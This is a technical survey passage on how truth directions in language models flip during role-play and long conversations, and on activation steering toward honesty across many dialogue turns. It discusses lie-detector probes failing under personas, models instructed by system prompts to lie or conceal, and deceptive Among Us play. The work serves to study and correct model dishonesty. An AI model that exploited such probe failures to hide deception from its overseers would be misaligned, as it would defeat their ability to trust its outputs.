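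Lampinen and colleagues then tested the direction on two conversations that Gemma hadn't written. In the first, which comes from earlier research, a person talks with a model about whether it is conscious. In the second, written by another language model, the assistant describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. They presented the assistant's lines to Gemma as if Gemma had written them, and tested the questions at different points in each conversation.

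### The margin score

Let φ(q, a) be the probe's score for answer a to question q, which is w · h + b before σ turns it into a probability. A positive score means that the probe classifies the answer as factual. The margin score adds up the differences between correct and incorrect answers:

margin = Σ [φ(q, correct answer) − φ(q, incorrect answer)]

The next table works this out for one question, "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are subjective conscious experiences). Lampinen and colleagues count "No" as correct. The scores are invented because the paper doesn't give scores for individual questions.

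| Situation | Score for "No" | Score for "Yes" | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the conversation | 2.0 | −1.5 | 3.5 |
| Both scores fall equally | −1.0 | −4.5 | 3.5 |
| The scores flip | −2.0 | 0.5 | −2.5 |

In the middle row, the margin stays the same, but a probe with a threshold at zero would now reject the correct answer. The margin therefore doesn't reveal when the scores for correct and incorrect answers shift together. Lampinen and colleagues saw some of this in the consciousness conversation, where scores for all answers drifted downwards, in addition to the flip.

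For n questions, the constant b cancels out and the margin equals n(w · v), where v is the difference-of-means steering vector for the same answers. If the margin is negative, the old direction w is more than 90° from a steering vector computed after the conversation. Pushing along w would then, on average, move these hidden states away from the correct answers and towards the incorrect ones.

A flipped probe would also cause methods that steer only when they detect an error to steer the true answers and leave the false ones unchanged.

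### What flipped and what held

For the generic questions, the margin stayed roughly the same throughout both conversations. For the questions on each conversation's topic, it started positive and ended negative. The accuracy of the model's own answers followed a similar pattern:

| Questions | No conversation (%) | Opposite day (%) | After consciousness (%) | After chakras (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
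| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| Model identity | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | – |
| Chakras | 77.8 | – | – | 0 |

Whether a model is conscious is disputed, so which answers are factual in the first conversation is debatable. The chakras conversation avoids most of this problem, and the model ended up answering every question on that topic wrongly. Errors also spread a little beyond the topic being discussed. After the assistant had called itself a god, the model gave more wrong answers about whether it was a language model.

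Replaying replies the model didn't write is artificial, so Lampinen and colleagues repeated the consciousness conversation with Gemma writing its own. The probe's readings for questions about the topic flipped again. Using hidden states from another layer wouldn't have helped much, because the flip was already present around layers 24 to 26, where the probe could first detect factuality reliably, and it persisted in later layers.

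Finding the direction with a different method, Contrast-Consistent Search, did not help either. This method looks for a direction without labels, by requiring consistent scores for the two answers to a question. In 70 of 100 runs, it found a direction that correctly classified at least 90% of the generic questions when no conversation came before them. After the conversations, these directions often did worse than chance on the topic questions, and sometimes even on the generic ones.

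The effect was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and nearly absent in the 4-billion-parameter version. This could be because larger models adapt more to their context, or because the smallest one doesn't follow a long conversation well. Lampinen and colleagues also tried Qwen3 14B, but it answered only 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly to begin with, about the same as guessing, so they could repeat only the opposite-day test, in which the direction flipped. The evidence from longer conversations therefore comes from a single family of models.

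This evidence also comes from few conversations and probably few questions. The percentages in the table are consistent with sets of 22 questions on consciousness and 18 on chakras, though the sets could be larger.

### Why the model's role may matter

Lampinen and colleagues think the flips occur because the conversation puts the model in a role, not because its knowledge has changed. Their best evidence is a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they are conscious. Within a few turns, the scores began to swing back and forth depending on which side the model was playing. The scores wouldn't reverse with every message if there had been a lasting change in what the model treats as true.

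Clearly labelled fiction changed the scores much less than the conversations did. In these tests, the user asked for a story and the model's turn contained one. A story about a civilisation living inside the sun hardly changed the scores, while a story about a conscious language model with Gemma's own name changed them more. Text on a topic is therefore not enough to flip the direction, even in the model's own turn.

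A correction can partly undo the change. Lampinen and colleagues added one exchange to the chakras conversation, in which the user asks the model to report any problems with its earlier replies and the model criticises them. The scores for the topic questions moved well back towards the correct answers, but the margin didn't rise above chance. The margin for generic questions unexpectedly shrank, although the model still answered 94.8% of them correctly.

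### Steering before the answer

The probe uses the hidden state after the answer is already in the text, so none of these results show what happens when someone steers the model. Lampinen and colleagues therefore ran a separate test with a different direction. They fitted this direction to predict, from the hidden state just before the answer, whether the answer would be "Yes" or "No". They again used generic questions with and without the opposite-day prompt.

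Shifting Gemma's hidden states along this direction made it more likely to answer "Yes" to the topic questions when there was no prior conversation, but less likely after the chakras conversation. For the consciousness questions, the effect was similar before and after the conversation.

The margin flipped in both conversations, but the effect of steering reversed in only one, so the margin is a poor guide to what steering will do. The results can differ because the directions come from different tokens and represent different things. A flipped probe alone therefore doesn't show that a steering vector has stopped working.

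The test also doesn't measure whether steering makes answers more accurate. Half of the correct answers are "No", so a push towards "Yes" would fix some mistakes and cause others. After the chakras conversation, all of the model's answers were wrong, so flipping any of them would have made it correct. The reversal shows that an edit can have an unexpected effect late in a conversation. This is a serious concern for factuality methods, although Lampinen and colleagues didn't test any.

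### Role-play in a single prompt

If roles cause the flip, a short instruction to play a character might be enough to produce it. Later experiments suggest the result depends heavily on the probe's training data. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (September 2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues gave Gemma 3 27B and two other models 15 personas that reject basic facts, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a wizard from the Harry Potter books. They placed true and false answers after the same persona prompt and checked whether nine probes could tell the true answers from the false ones.

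One earlier probe had an AUC of 0.982 on Gemma 3 27B when the true answers followed an ordinary assistant prompt and the false ones followed a persona prompt. When both kinds of answer followed the persona prompt, the AUC fell to 0.201, so the probe usually ranked false answers above true ones. It was apparently detecting something other than truth. In separate tests, von Klinski and colleagues found that many of the probes tracked whether an answer followed instructions or how probable it was.

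Their own probe performed much better, with an AUC of 0.900 on Gemma 3 27B. A third of its training data consisted of questions with a system prompt instructing the model to give the wrong answer. This safeguard is nearly the same as the opposite-day examples, yet Lampinen and colleagues' probe flipped on the same model.

The difference could have several causes. The probe from von Klinski and colleagues reads the hidden state at the end of the reply instead of at the word "Yes" or "No". Their questions have well-established answers, and a one-sentence prompt may influence the model less than a long conversation. The probe also did worse on the wizard than on average, with an AUC of only 0.693. They suggest that fictional worlds may be harder because the training text describes them in such detail. The same could apply to chakras. However, they tested only single-turn exchanges and leave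 longer conversations to future work.

A model can play a role while its representation of truth stays mostly unchanged. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) used prompts, examples in the context and fine-tuning on in-character answers to have Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin. On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, fine-tuning raised the score of false claims the figure would have believed by only 0.05. When challenged on such a claim, the fine-tuned model defended it only 14% of the time. Prompts and examples likewise changed what the model said far more than how it represented the claims.

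By contrast, training a model on bad medical advice raised the scores of the most affected falsehoods by 0.28. This training also made the model harmful on unrelated topics.

Sturgeon and colleagues mostly put the statements in the user's turn, but scoring them in the model's own turn gave similar results. This makes it harder to explain the flips in Lampinen and colleagues' conversations by role alone. The flips may also depend on what the model has already asserted. In the chakras conversation, the assistant makes claims about the topic turn after turn, whereas the examples in Sturgeon and colleagues' contexts were facts about the person's life. If earlier assertions cause the flips, the problem could also arise in ordinary conversations when a model makes a false claim and the user asks a follow-up question about it.

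### Lies and mistakes inside the model

Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, studied how the direction changes across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B. They computed one direction while the model followed an instruction to be honest and another while it followed an instruction to lie. In the middle layers, once the hidden states for true and false statements had separated, the two directions were roughly parallel. In later layers they diverged until they were nearly opposite. The same happened when the prompt told the model to agree with a user's wrong opinion.

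For a single instruction to lie, this pattern would favour steering in the middle layers, before the directions diverge. The same approach may not work in a long conversation, because Lampinen and colleagues found no reliable layer before the flip.

Computing a new direction for each condition can itself produce part of an apparent rotation. *The Truth Was Never Gone* compared two kinds of probe on 14 versions of a prompt in one Llama model. Probes refitted for each prompt had AUCs from 0.080 to 1.000, while a single fixed probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. This objection doesn't apply to Lampinen and colleagues, who kept their direction fixed.

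Yang and colleagues also examined ordinary mistakes by comparing questions the model nearly always got right with questions it nearly always got wrong. On the second group, true and false statements were less clearly separated and formed curved patterns, so no single direction was well defined. This is a more basic problem for factuality steering than a flipped direction, which could in principle be corrected by reversing the vector's sign.

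### Longer context without a role

Truth directions also shift when nobody asks the model to pretend. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) tested three kinds of probe on four models and found that even irrelevant context had a sizeable effect on the probes' truth scores for a sentence.

*How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) measured how far the direction for factuality turns when the prompt includes a relevant passage, such as a fact-check or a film synopsis. The angle between the directions with and without the passage was close to 90° in early layers and smallest in the middle ones, but never zero. Passages that contradicted what the model had learned produced larger angles than passages that agreed with it.

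If the angle between the old and new directions is below 90°, a fixed steering vector still pushes the right way, but less strongly. At 60°, only half of the push goes in the new direction. In most cases the passage also moved true and false answers further apart, so a push of fixed size would cover a smaller share of the distance between them. Both effects could make an intervention strength that was well chosen at the start of a conversation too weak later, even if the direction stays roughly right.

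A probe for a different property also failed in longer conversations without role-play. The probe in *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) detects whether a user has left out information needed to answer a question. When trained on single questions, it classified the information as complete one or two turns too early in 74% to 98% of conversations. Probes trained on multi-turn conversations did better, though part of their advantage may come from cues in the users' wording.

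The models' stated opinions also change with context. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their position, had them discuss or read about the subject, and then asked again. The discussions lasted ten rounds and covered moral dilemmas and requests that raise safety issues. Some were debates in which two models argued opposite sides, and in others one model tried to persuade the other. The reading and research tasks used political topics. The table shows how often the stated position changed.

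| Model | Debate (%) | Persuasion (%) | Reading (%) | Research (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 72.7 | 13.5 | 1.7 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 | 27.2 | 18.4 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4 | 37.8 | 12.2 | 10.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 24.4 | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 13.0 | 9.5 |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2 | 10.8 |

In the persuasion test, stated positions changed mostly in the first few rounds, while the models' choices of action kept changing. Geng and colleagues gave the models no characters to play, although telling a model which side to defend in a debate is close to giving it one. The reading results are better evidence that context can shift answers without any role. But these were opinions, which a model can have good reasons to change, and nobody measured the hidden states. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that changes like the ones they found may explain such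 shifts, but this remains a guess.

### Are fixed directions unsafe in every dialogue?

The complete reversals suggest that fixed factuality directions fail only when the conversation puts the model in a role, rather than in any dialogue. The reversals occurred when a game, an instruction or a conversation had the model say false things, and the generic questions kept their positive margin even after the assistant had called itself a god. An ordinary change of topic, such as from tax rules to mortgages, probably won't reverse the direction.

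The direction can change even when nobody has assigned the model a role. Ordinary passages rotate it partway, and a user who keeps insisting on a false belief may lead the model into a role without assigning one. A developer can't easily tell from the outside when this has happened. Checking the probe on generic questions during the conversation wouldn't reveal it, because the probe keeps working on those questions.

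No one appears to have repeated the long-conversation tests on another family of models or on everyday topics. Replaying the *KnowMT-Bench* conversations with planted errors to an open model could show whether an ordinary mistake also flips the factuality direction.

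## Steering across many turns of dialogue

Even if the direction for factuality stays the same throughout a conversation, steering along it may not have a steady effect, because each steered reply becomes part of the context for the next steered reply. Two experiments from 2026 kept steering on for entire conversations, one for up to 10 turns and the other for 20. They measured honesty, compassion and whether the replies kept to a chosen theme. Neither scored factual claims, so they can show whether steering still works late in a conversation, but not whether it makes the conversation more accurate.

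### Three ways to push a model back towards honesty

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, used a system prompt (the standing instruction before the user's first message) to instruct models to be dishonest or dismissive, then tried to undo its effect by steering. Their main model was Llama-3.3-70B. They repeated the tests on Qwen3-32B in the first version of the paper and on Qwen3.6-27B in the revised version.

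Herbster and colleagues found the honesty direction by having the model answer the same questions under honest and dishonest system prompts. In one question, a user asks whether to drink more coffee because a study links it to less cancer. They averaged the hidden states over the whole reply, whereas ITI learns its directions from the last token of an answer. They fitted a linear probe to separate honest from dishonest replies. The probe's weights, scaled to length 1, give the direction v. Each hidden state h has a position ρ = h · v along this direction, and the probe's decision boundary is a point m on the same line.

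Let μ₊ and μ₋ be the average positions of honest and dishonest replies, and σ₊ the standard deviation of the honest ones. The paper compares three edits:

- Fixed addition moves every token by the same amount: h′ = h + α(μ₊ − μ₋)v.
- The target shift acts only if ρ < m. It moves the token to the position s = μ₊ + ασ₊, so h′ = h + (s − ρ)v.
- The mirror edit also acts only if ρ < m, and reflects the token across the boundary: h′ = h + 2α(m − ρ)v. With α = 1, a token 3 units below the boundary ends up 3 units above it.

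The next table shows the edits applied to three tokens, using the invented values μ₋ = 2, μ₊ = 6, m = 4 and σ₊ = 0.5.

| Position before the edit | Fixed addition, α = 1 | Target shift, α = 2 | Mirror edit, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (clearly dishonest) | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| 3.9 (just below the boundary) | 7.9 | 7 | 4.1 |
| 6.5 (honest) | 10.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

Fixed addition leaves the first token below the honest average. Raising α to 1.5 would bring it to 7 but also push the honest token to 12.5, far beyond where honest replies normally lie. The two selective edits do not change the honest token. They differ most just below the boundary, where the target shift moves a token by 3.1 and the mirror edit moves it by 0.2.

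In the first version's dialogue tests on Llama, fixed addition moved every token's hidden state by three times the distance between the averages for honesty (α = 3) and by twice the distance for compassion (α = 2). All the edits acted at a single layer, about a third of the way up the model, and on every token, including those in the system prompt and the user's messages.

### Honesty over five turns, compassion over ten

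The first version's honesty test has 20 scenarios. In each, the user makes five different false claims, one per turn, on subjects such as ancient Egypt, genetics or the *Titanic*, and the system prompt tells the model to confirm them. GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, rated the honesty of each reply from 0 to 100, with access to the correct answer.

Without steering, the model's honesty score was below 8. With any of the three edits, the score rose from turn to turn and reached about 70 by the fifth. Coherence stayed above 90, close to the 93 to 94 of a model with an honest system prompt. The edits differed mainly in how repetitive the text became. By the last turn, about 35% of the sentences written under fixed addition closely matched a sentence from an earlier turn, a higher share than under the selective edits.

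The rise in honesty suggests that honest replies produced by steering can make later replies more honest. After a few honest replies, the context contains examples of the model correcting the user, which may weaken the influence of the system prompt. But the claims followed a scripted order, so the later ones may have been easier to correct.

The revised version uses 20 different scenarios that test whether the model discloses what its system prompt tells it to conceal. Herbster and colleagues report that Qwen3.6-27B was as stable across turns as Llama.

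Each conversation in the compassion test lasts ten turns. An unsteered copy of the model plays a distressed person looking for support, while the system prompt tells the assistant to be cold. The first version of the test has 20 conversations and the revised one has 40. The table shows approximate results for Llama in the first version.

| Set-up | Compassion, first → last turn | Coherence | Reused sentences, last turn (%) |
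|---|---|---|---|
| Compassionate prompt, no steering | 80 → 75 | above 85 | 45 |
| Cold prompt, fixed addition | 79 → 75 | 90 → 70 | 85 |
| Cold prompt, target shift | 75 → 75 | above 85 | 60 |
| Cold prompt, mirror edit | 70 → 55 | above 85 | 40 |

On compassion alone, fixed addition did as well as a model with a compassionate prompt, but by the tenth turn, 85% of its sentences repeated earlier ones. Some of this repetition is normal, because every turn adds sentences that a later one could match, and even the unsteered model reached 45%.

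The mirror edit produced the least repetition, but its effect on compassion faded the most. The target shift kept compassion steady but produced somewhat more repetition. Selective editing therefore reduced the side effects of steering, but neither version matched the unsteered compassionate model on both measures.

A factuality test could easily miss this kind of repetition. If a reply about a drug repeats nine correct claims from earlier turns and adds one new claim that is wrong, its factual precision is 90%, even though it adds no correct information. A fair score for steered dialogue would have to count the new correct claims in each turn.

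### Undoing a lie doesn't add knowledge

The first honesty test comes close to a test of factual accuracy, because the judge compares each reply with a correct answer. But Llama mostly knew these answers, since it scored 92 on similar single questions with an honest system prompt and no steering. The steering therefore only had to undo an instruction to lie. The judge rated whether a reply disclosed the truth about the disputed claim, so a wrong detail elsewhere might not have affected the score.

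The same limit applies to MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model under pressure contradicts its own beliefs, true or false. Steering raised Qwen3.6-27B's honesty score from 63.2% to between 76.0% and 78.8%.

Steering for honesty can also make ordinary replies worse. The revised experiments compared steered replies with unsteered ones on AlpacaEval, a set of general requests, where a win rate of 50% means no loss. At the strengths chosen for honesty on Llama, the mirror edit won about 42% of the time, while fixed addition and the target shift each won about 9%. Herbster and colleagues attribute the target shift's poor result to the position of the decision boundary. On Llama, tokens from ordinary text lie near or below the boundary, so the target shift treats them as dishonest and moves them a long way. The mirror edit barely moves them, as in the second row of the worked example. The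 problem didn't occur on Qwen3.6-27B.

This could be a problem for factuality methods, because biographies and medical explanations consist largely of ordinary text. A threshold that separates lies from honest answers may be wrong for a sentence that lists someone's employers.

The coherence score doesn't reliably detect this damage. In another test, with a system prompt instructing Llama to be abusive, fixed addition at α = 3 left coherence at 90.5 out of 100. But fixed addition at the same strength and a nearby layer won only 6% of the AlpacaEval comparisons. Stable coherence over five turns is therefore weak evidence that the replies remained useful.

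The revised version also tests a longer interaction, the game *Among Us*, in which two impostors must deceive the other players to win. When Llama played the impostors, steering them towards honesty raised the other players' win rate from 49% to 95% with the target shift and to 80% with the mirror edit. The target shift had badly damaged the same model's ordinary replies, so some of the impostors steered with it may have lost because they played badly. The mirror edit's result is therefore better evidence that honesty steering can last through a long exchange.

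### Twenty turns on one theme

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) introduces Contrastive Covariance Steering (CCS), which edits every token but is designed to remove everything unrelated to the intended concept from the steering vector. An ordinary difference of means also captures incidental differences between the two sets of examples, such as topic, style or length.

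CCS computes its vector in five steps:

1. Collect hidden states for examples of many concepts. Compute the mean for each concept, and then the average μ of these means.
2. For each concept c, compute the matrix S꜀, the average of (h − μ)(h − μ)ᵀ over its examples. It records how far the examples lie from the common centre, and in which directions.
3. For the target concept t, compute A = Sₜ − r × (average of S꜀ over the other concepts), where r sets how heavily to penalise shared variation.
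4. Find the k eigenvectors of A with the largest eigenvalues. These are the directions in which the target concept varies a lot and the others vary little.
5. Project the target's mean minus μ onto these directions. The result is the steering vector.

Suppose there are only two directions, one for mentions of islands and one for a chatty style. The island examples have a scatter of 5 in each direction, while the other concepts average 1 in the first and 6 in the second. With r = 1, A has the values 5 − 1 = 4 and 5 − 6 = −1, so CCS with k = 1 keeps the first direction and drops the second. This turns a mean difference of (2, 1) into a steering vector of (2, 0).

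Xenos and colleagues tested this with vectors built from skewed examples, about 90% of which came from one cluster of topics. Without the projection, the vector pointed largely in the direction of the irrelevant topic (a cosine similarity of 0.85), and its steering score fell by 46%. With the projection, the similarity was 0.07 and the score fell by only 12%. Truth vectors might benefit from the same projection, since the true answers in TruthfulQA contain more negations than the false ones.

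In the 20-turn test, Xenos and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B towards five themes: textures, pharmaceutical regulation, negative reviews of art, mathematics and islands. Each method produced 30 conversations with up to 300 tokens per reply. The follow-up questions were the same in every conversation and referred back to what the model had already written. The researchers chose the settings on the first turn and kept them for the other 19.

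A language model rated each reply from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the theme and how fluent it was. The table shows the share of replies that scored at least 1, averaged over the first three turns and the last three.

| Method | On theme (%) | Fluent (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 95 → 98 | 98 → 83 | 93 → 80 |
| Linear-AcT | 66 → 59 | 83 → 76 | 52 → 37 |
| Contrastive activation addition | 51 → 50 | 65 → 13 | 36 → 10 |
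| RepE | 30 → 34 | 39 → 6 | 15 → 2 |
| System prompt, no steering | 91 → 71 | 100 → 100 | 91 → 71 |
| Neither | 2 → 2 | 100 → 100 | 2 → 2 |

Contrastive activation addition adds the ordinary difference of means to the hidden state. RepE also adds a fixed direction, whereas Linear-AcT rescales and shifts each number in the hidden state.

Contrastive activation addition kept the replies on theme until the end, but they turned into repetition loops. With a system prompt, the replies stayed fluent, but fewer of them kept to the theme. CCS kept the replies on theme, but the share that weren't fluent rose from 2% to 17%.

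At the end, CCS leads the system prompt by 80% to 71%, a difference of about eight replies out of 90. This could be chance, especially since replies from the same conversation aren't independent. The gap between CCS and the other steering methods is far too large to be chance. But those methods produced many poor replies from the start, and a lower strength might have kept their text fluent for longer, with a weaker effect on the theme.

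The steered model always picked the most probable next token, which makes loops more likely. This can't fully explain the loops, because the unsteered model picked tokens the same way and stayed fluent throughout.

After the first turn, the judge no longer rated whether a reply answered the user's question. A later reply could therefore count as a success if it discussed islands in good English, even if it ignored the question. Steering toward a theme is also easier than steering toward factual accuracy, because almost any sentence can mention an island, but a factual question may have only one right answer.

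The same paper tests truthfulness, but only on short answers. On TruthfulQA, CCS raised the combined score for truth and informativeness from 51.8% to 80.3% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 79.5% to 92.2% on Gemma-2-9B. It also did better than prompting on all three models in the comparison. These are large gains for fairly recent models, although scores on this benchmark depend heavily on which judge grades the answers. Xenos and colleagues didn't use the truth vectors in the 20-turn conversations, so nobody knows whether the gain would last beyond the first answer.

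### How an edit stays in the cache

Xenos and colleagues link the decline of the other steering methods to the key-value cache, which stays in place from one turn to the next. In their set-up, this works as follows:

1. While the model writes its first reply with an edit at layer 21, the cache for the layers above fills with keys and values from edited states, as in a single answer.
2. The user sends another message. The model reads it with the old cache in place, so in the upper layers, the hidden states of the user's words take in values from the edited tokens.
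3. The tokens of the second reply read all of these entries and also receive their own push. Their keys and values reflect both influences, and they join the cache for the third turn.

An edit can therefore affect text that the model writes many turns later, but the cache alone probably can't make the effect grow without limit. Attention takes a weighted average of the stored values, and the weights add up to 1. If the edit shifts the value of every edited token by the same amount δ, and those tokens receive a share w of the attention, the output shifts by wδ, which never exceeds δ, however long the conversation is.

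Most of this shift would also build up early. If the model attended equally to all tokens, and a 300-token reply followed a 100-token prompt, w would be 75% at the end of the first reply. After 20 such replies, with 20-token questions in between, it would be about 93%. This is only a rough guide, because the edit also changes the keys, and with them the attention weights, and each layer passes its altered output on to the next.

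The edit also affects later turns through the generated text, and this effect has no such limit. If steering makes a phrase more likely, the phrase soon appears in the conversation. Language models tend to repeat what is already in their context, so each copy makes another one more likely. The repetition loops under contrastive activation addition fit this explanation, as do the compassion conversations in the other experiment. There the software edited every token from the start, so w stayed at 100%, yet coherence under fixed addition fell steadily over the ten turns.

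Researchers could separate the two effects by stopping a steered conversation after ten turns and recomputing the cache from the same text without steering. If the model then wrote a better eleventh reply than with the old cache, the edits stored in that cache were harming the reply. Neither paper appears to include this comparison.

There is some evidence that the stored edits matter. Herbster and colleagues ran their single-turn tests twice, editing every token in one run and only the reply in the other. In two cases where both runs used the same layer and strength, editing the prompt as well raised honesty from 70 to 84 with the target shift, and compassion from 62 to 71 with the mirror edit. An edit to the prompt reaches the reply almost entirely through the stored keys and values, so these must have carried a substantial effect. The effect was helpful here because it weakened the harmful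 system prompt.

*From Passive to Persuasive* (2025) measures carry-over more directly by comparing two-turn conversations with steering in neither turn, only the first, only the second, or both. If the second reply differs depending on whether the first was steered, the effect has outlasted the edit, although the comparison doesn't separate effects carried by the text from those carried by the cache. The experiments concern emotional support and price negotiation, so they don't show whether a gain in accuracy would carry over.

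### Why selective edits may hold up better

Selective edits limit both effects because they store fewer altered keys and values and don't push tokens that are already in the right range towards unusual wording.

Selective edits may also stop on their own as a conversation improves. When the edit acts at a single layer, the altered entries don't reach the layers below it, so the position ρ that the software checks depends only on the text. As the conversation fills with honest replies, more tokens should land above the boundary without help, and the software should edit less. The honesty conversations fit this account, since the hidden states under selective edits gradually approached those of a model with an honest prompt, while fixed addition held them far beyond that point in every turn.

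This wouldn't hold for ITI, which edits attention heads in many layers, so its later edits act on hidden states that already contain the effects of earlier ones.

CCS pushes every token in the same direction and still worked after 20 turns, so steering can last without being selective. Each push is a fixed fraction of the hidden state's length, so it never becomes very large relative to that state. Nobody has tested a CCS vector with a selective edit, which might combine the advantages of both.

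Selective edits have two further weaknesses for factuality. They depend on a probe whose output means the same thing throughout a conversation, but a factuality probe's output can reverse partway through. Unlike backtracking methods, they also don't revise text the model has already generated, so a false claim they miss stays in the context for every later turn.

### Dialogue benchmarks that could score the facts

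No published experiment appears to have steered a model's hidden states across several turns and then checked the factual claims in its replies. Suitable benchmarks have existed since 2025, but their original evaluations covered only unsteered models.

*HalluHard* offers 950 opening questions. Fan and colleagues included open-weight models, which a steering test needs because steering changes a model's hidden states. Their judge searches the web and reads the full text of cited sources, including PDFs. Even the best configuration they tested, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, hallucinated about 30% of the time, so there is much room for improvement. But *HalluHard* requires citations, and steering can't supply them if the model never learned the references. Steering might reduce hallucinations on this benchmark mainly by making the model claim less.

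*KnowMT-Bench* is better suited to measuring how conversation changes the effect of steering, because it includes the same final question with and without the earlier turns. If researchers ran both conditions with and without steering, they could see how much of a gain on isolated questions remains in dialogue. The conversation format would have to stay the same, because hallucination increased when Chen and colleagues merged the earlier turns and the final question into one long prompt. They suggest that the dialogue format makes models more cautious.

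*VISTA* (Lewis, Perrault and colleagues, 2025) scores the factuality of dialogue turn by turn. It splits each turn into atomic claims and checks them against trusted sources and the earlier dialogue. It then sorts the claims it can't verify into opinions, contradictions, claims without evidence and abstentions. In tests with eight language models on four dialogue datasets, it detected hallucinations substantially better than FActScore.

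Steered models sometimes become more accurate only because they decline to answer, so counting abstentions separately would help. The check against earlier turns could reveal whether a steered model contradicts itself. Lewis and colleagues designed the method for finished text, so researchers could apply it to saved conversations from the 2026 experiments without running the steered models again. The best candidates are the honesty conversations about ancient Egypt and the *Titanic*, where the replies contain many checkable facts besides the one the judge scored.
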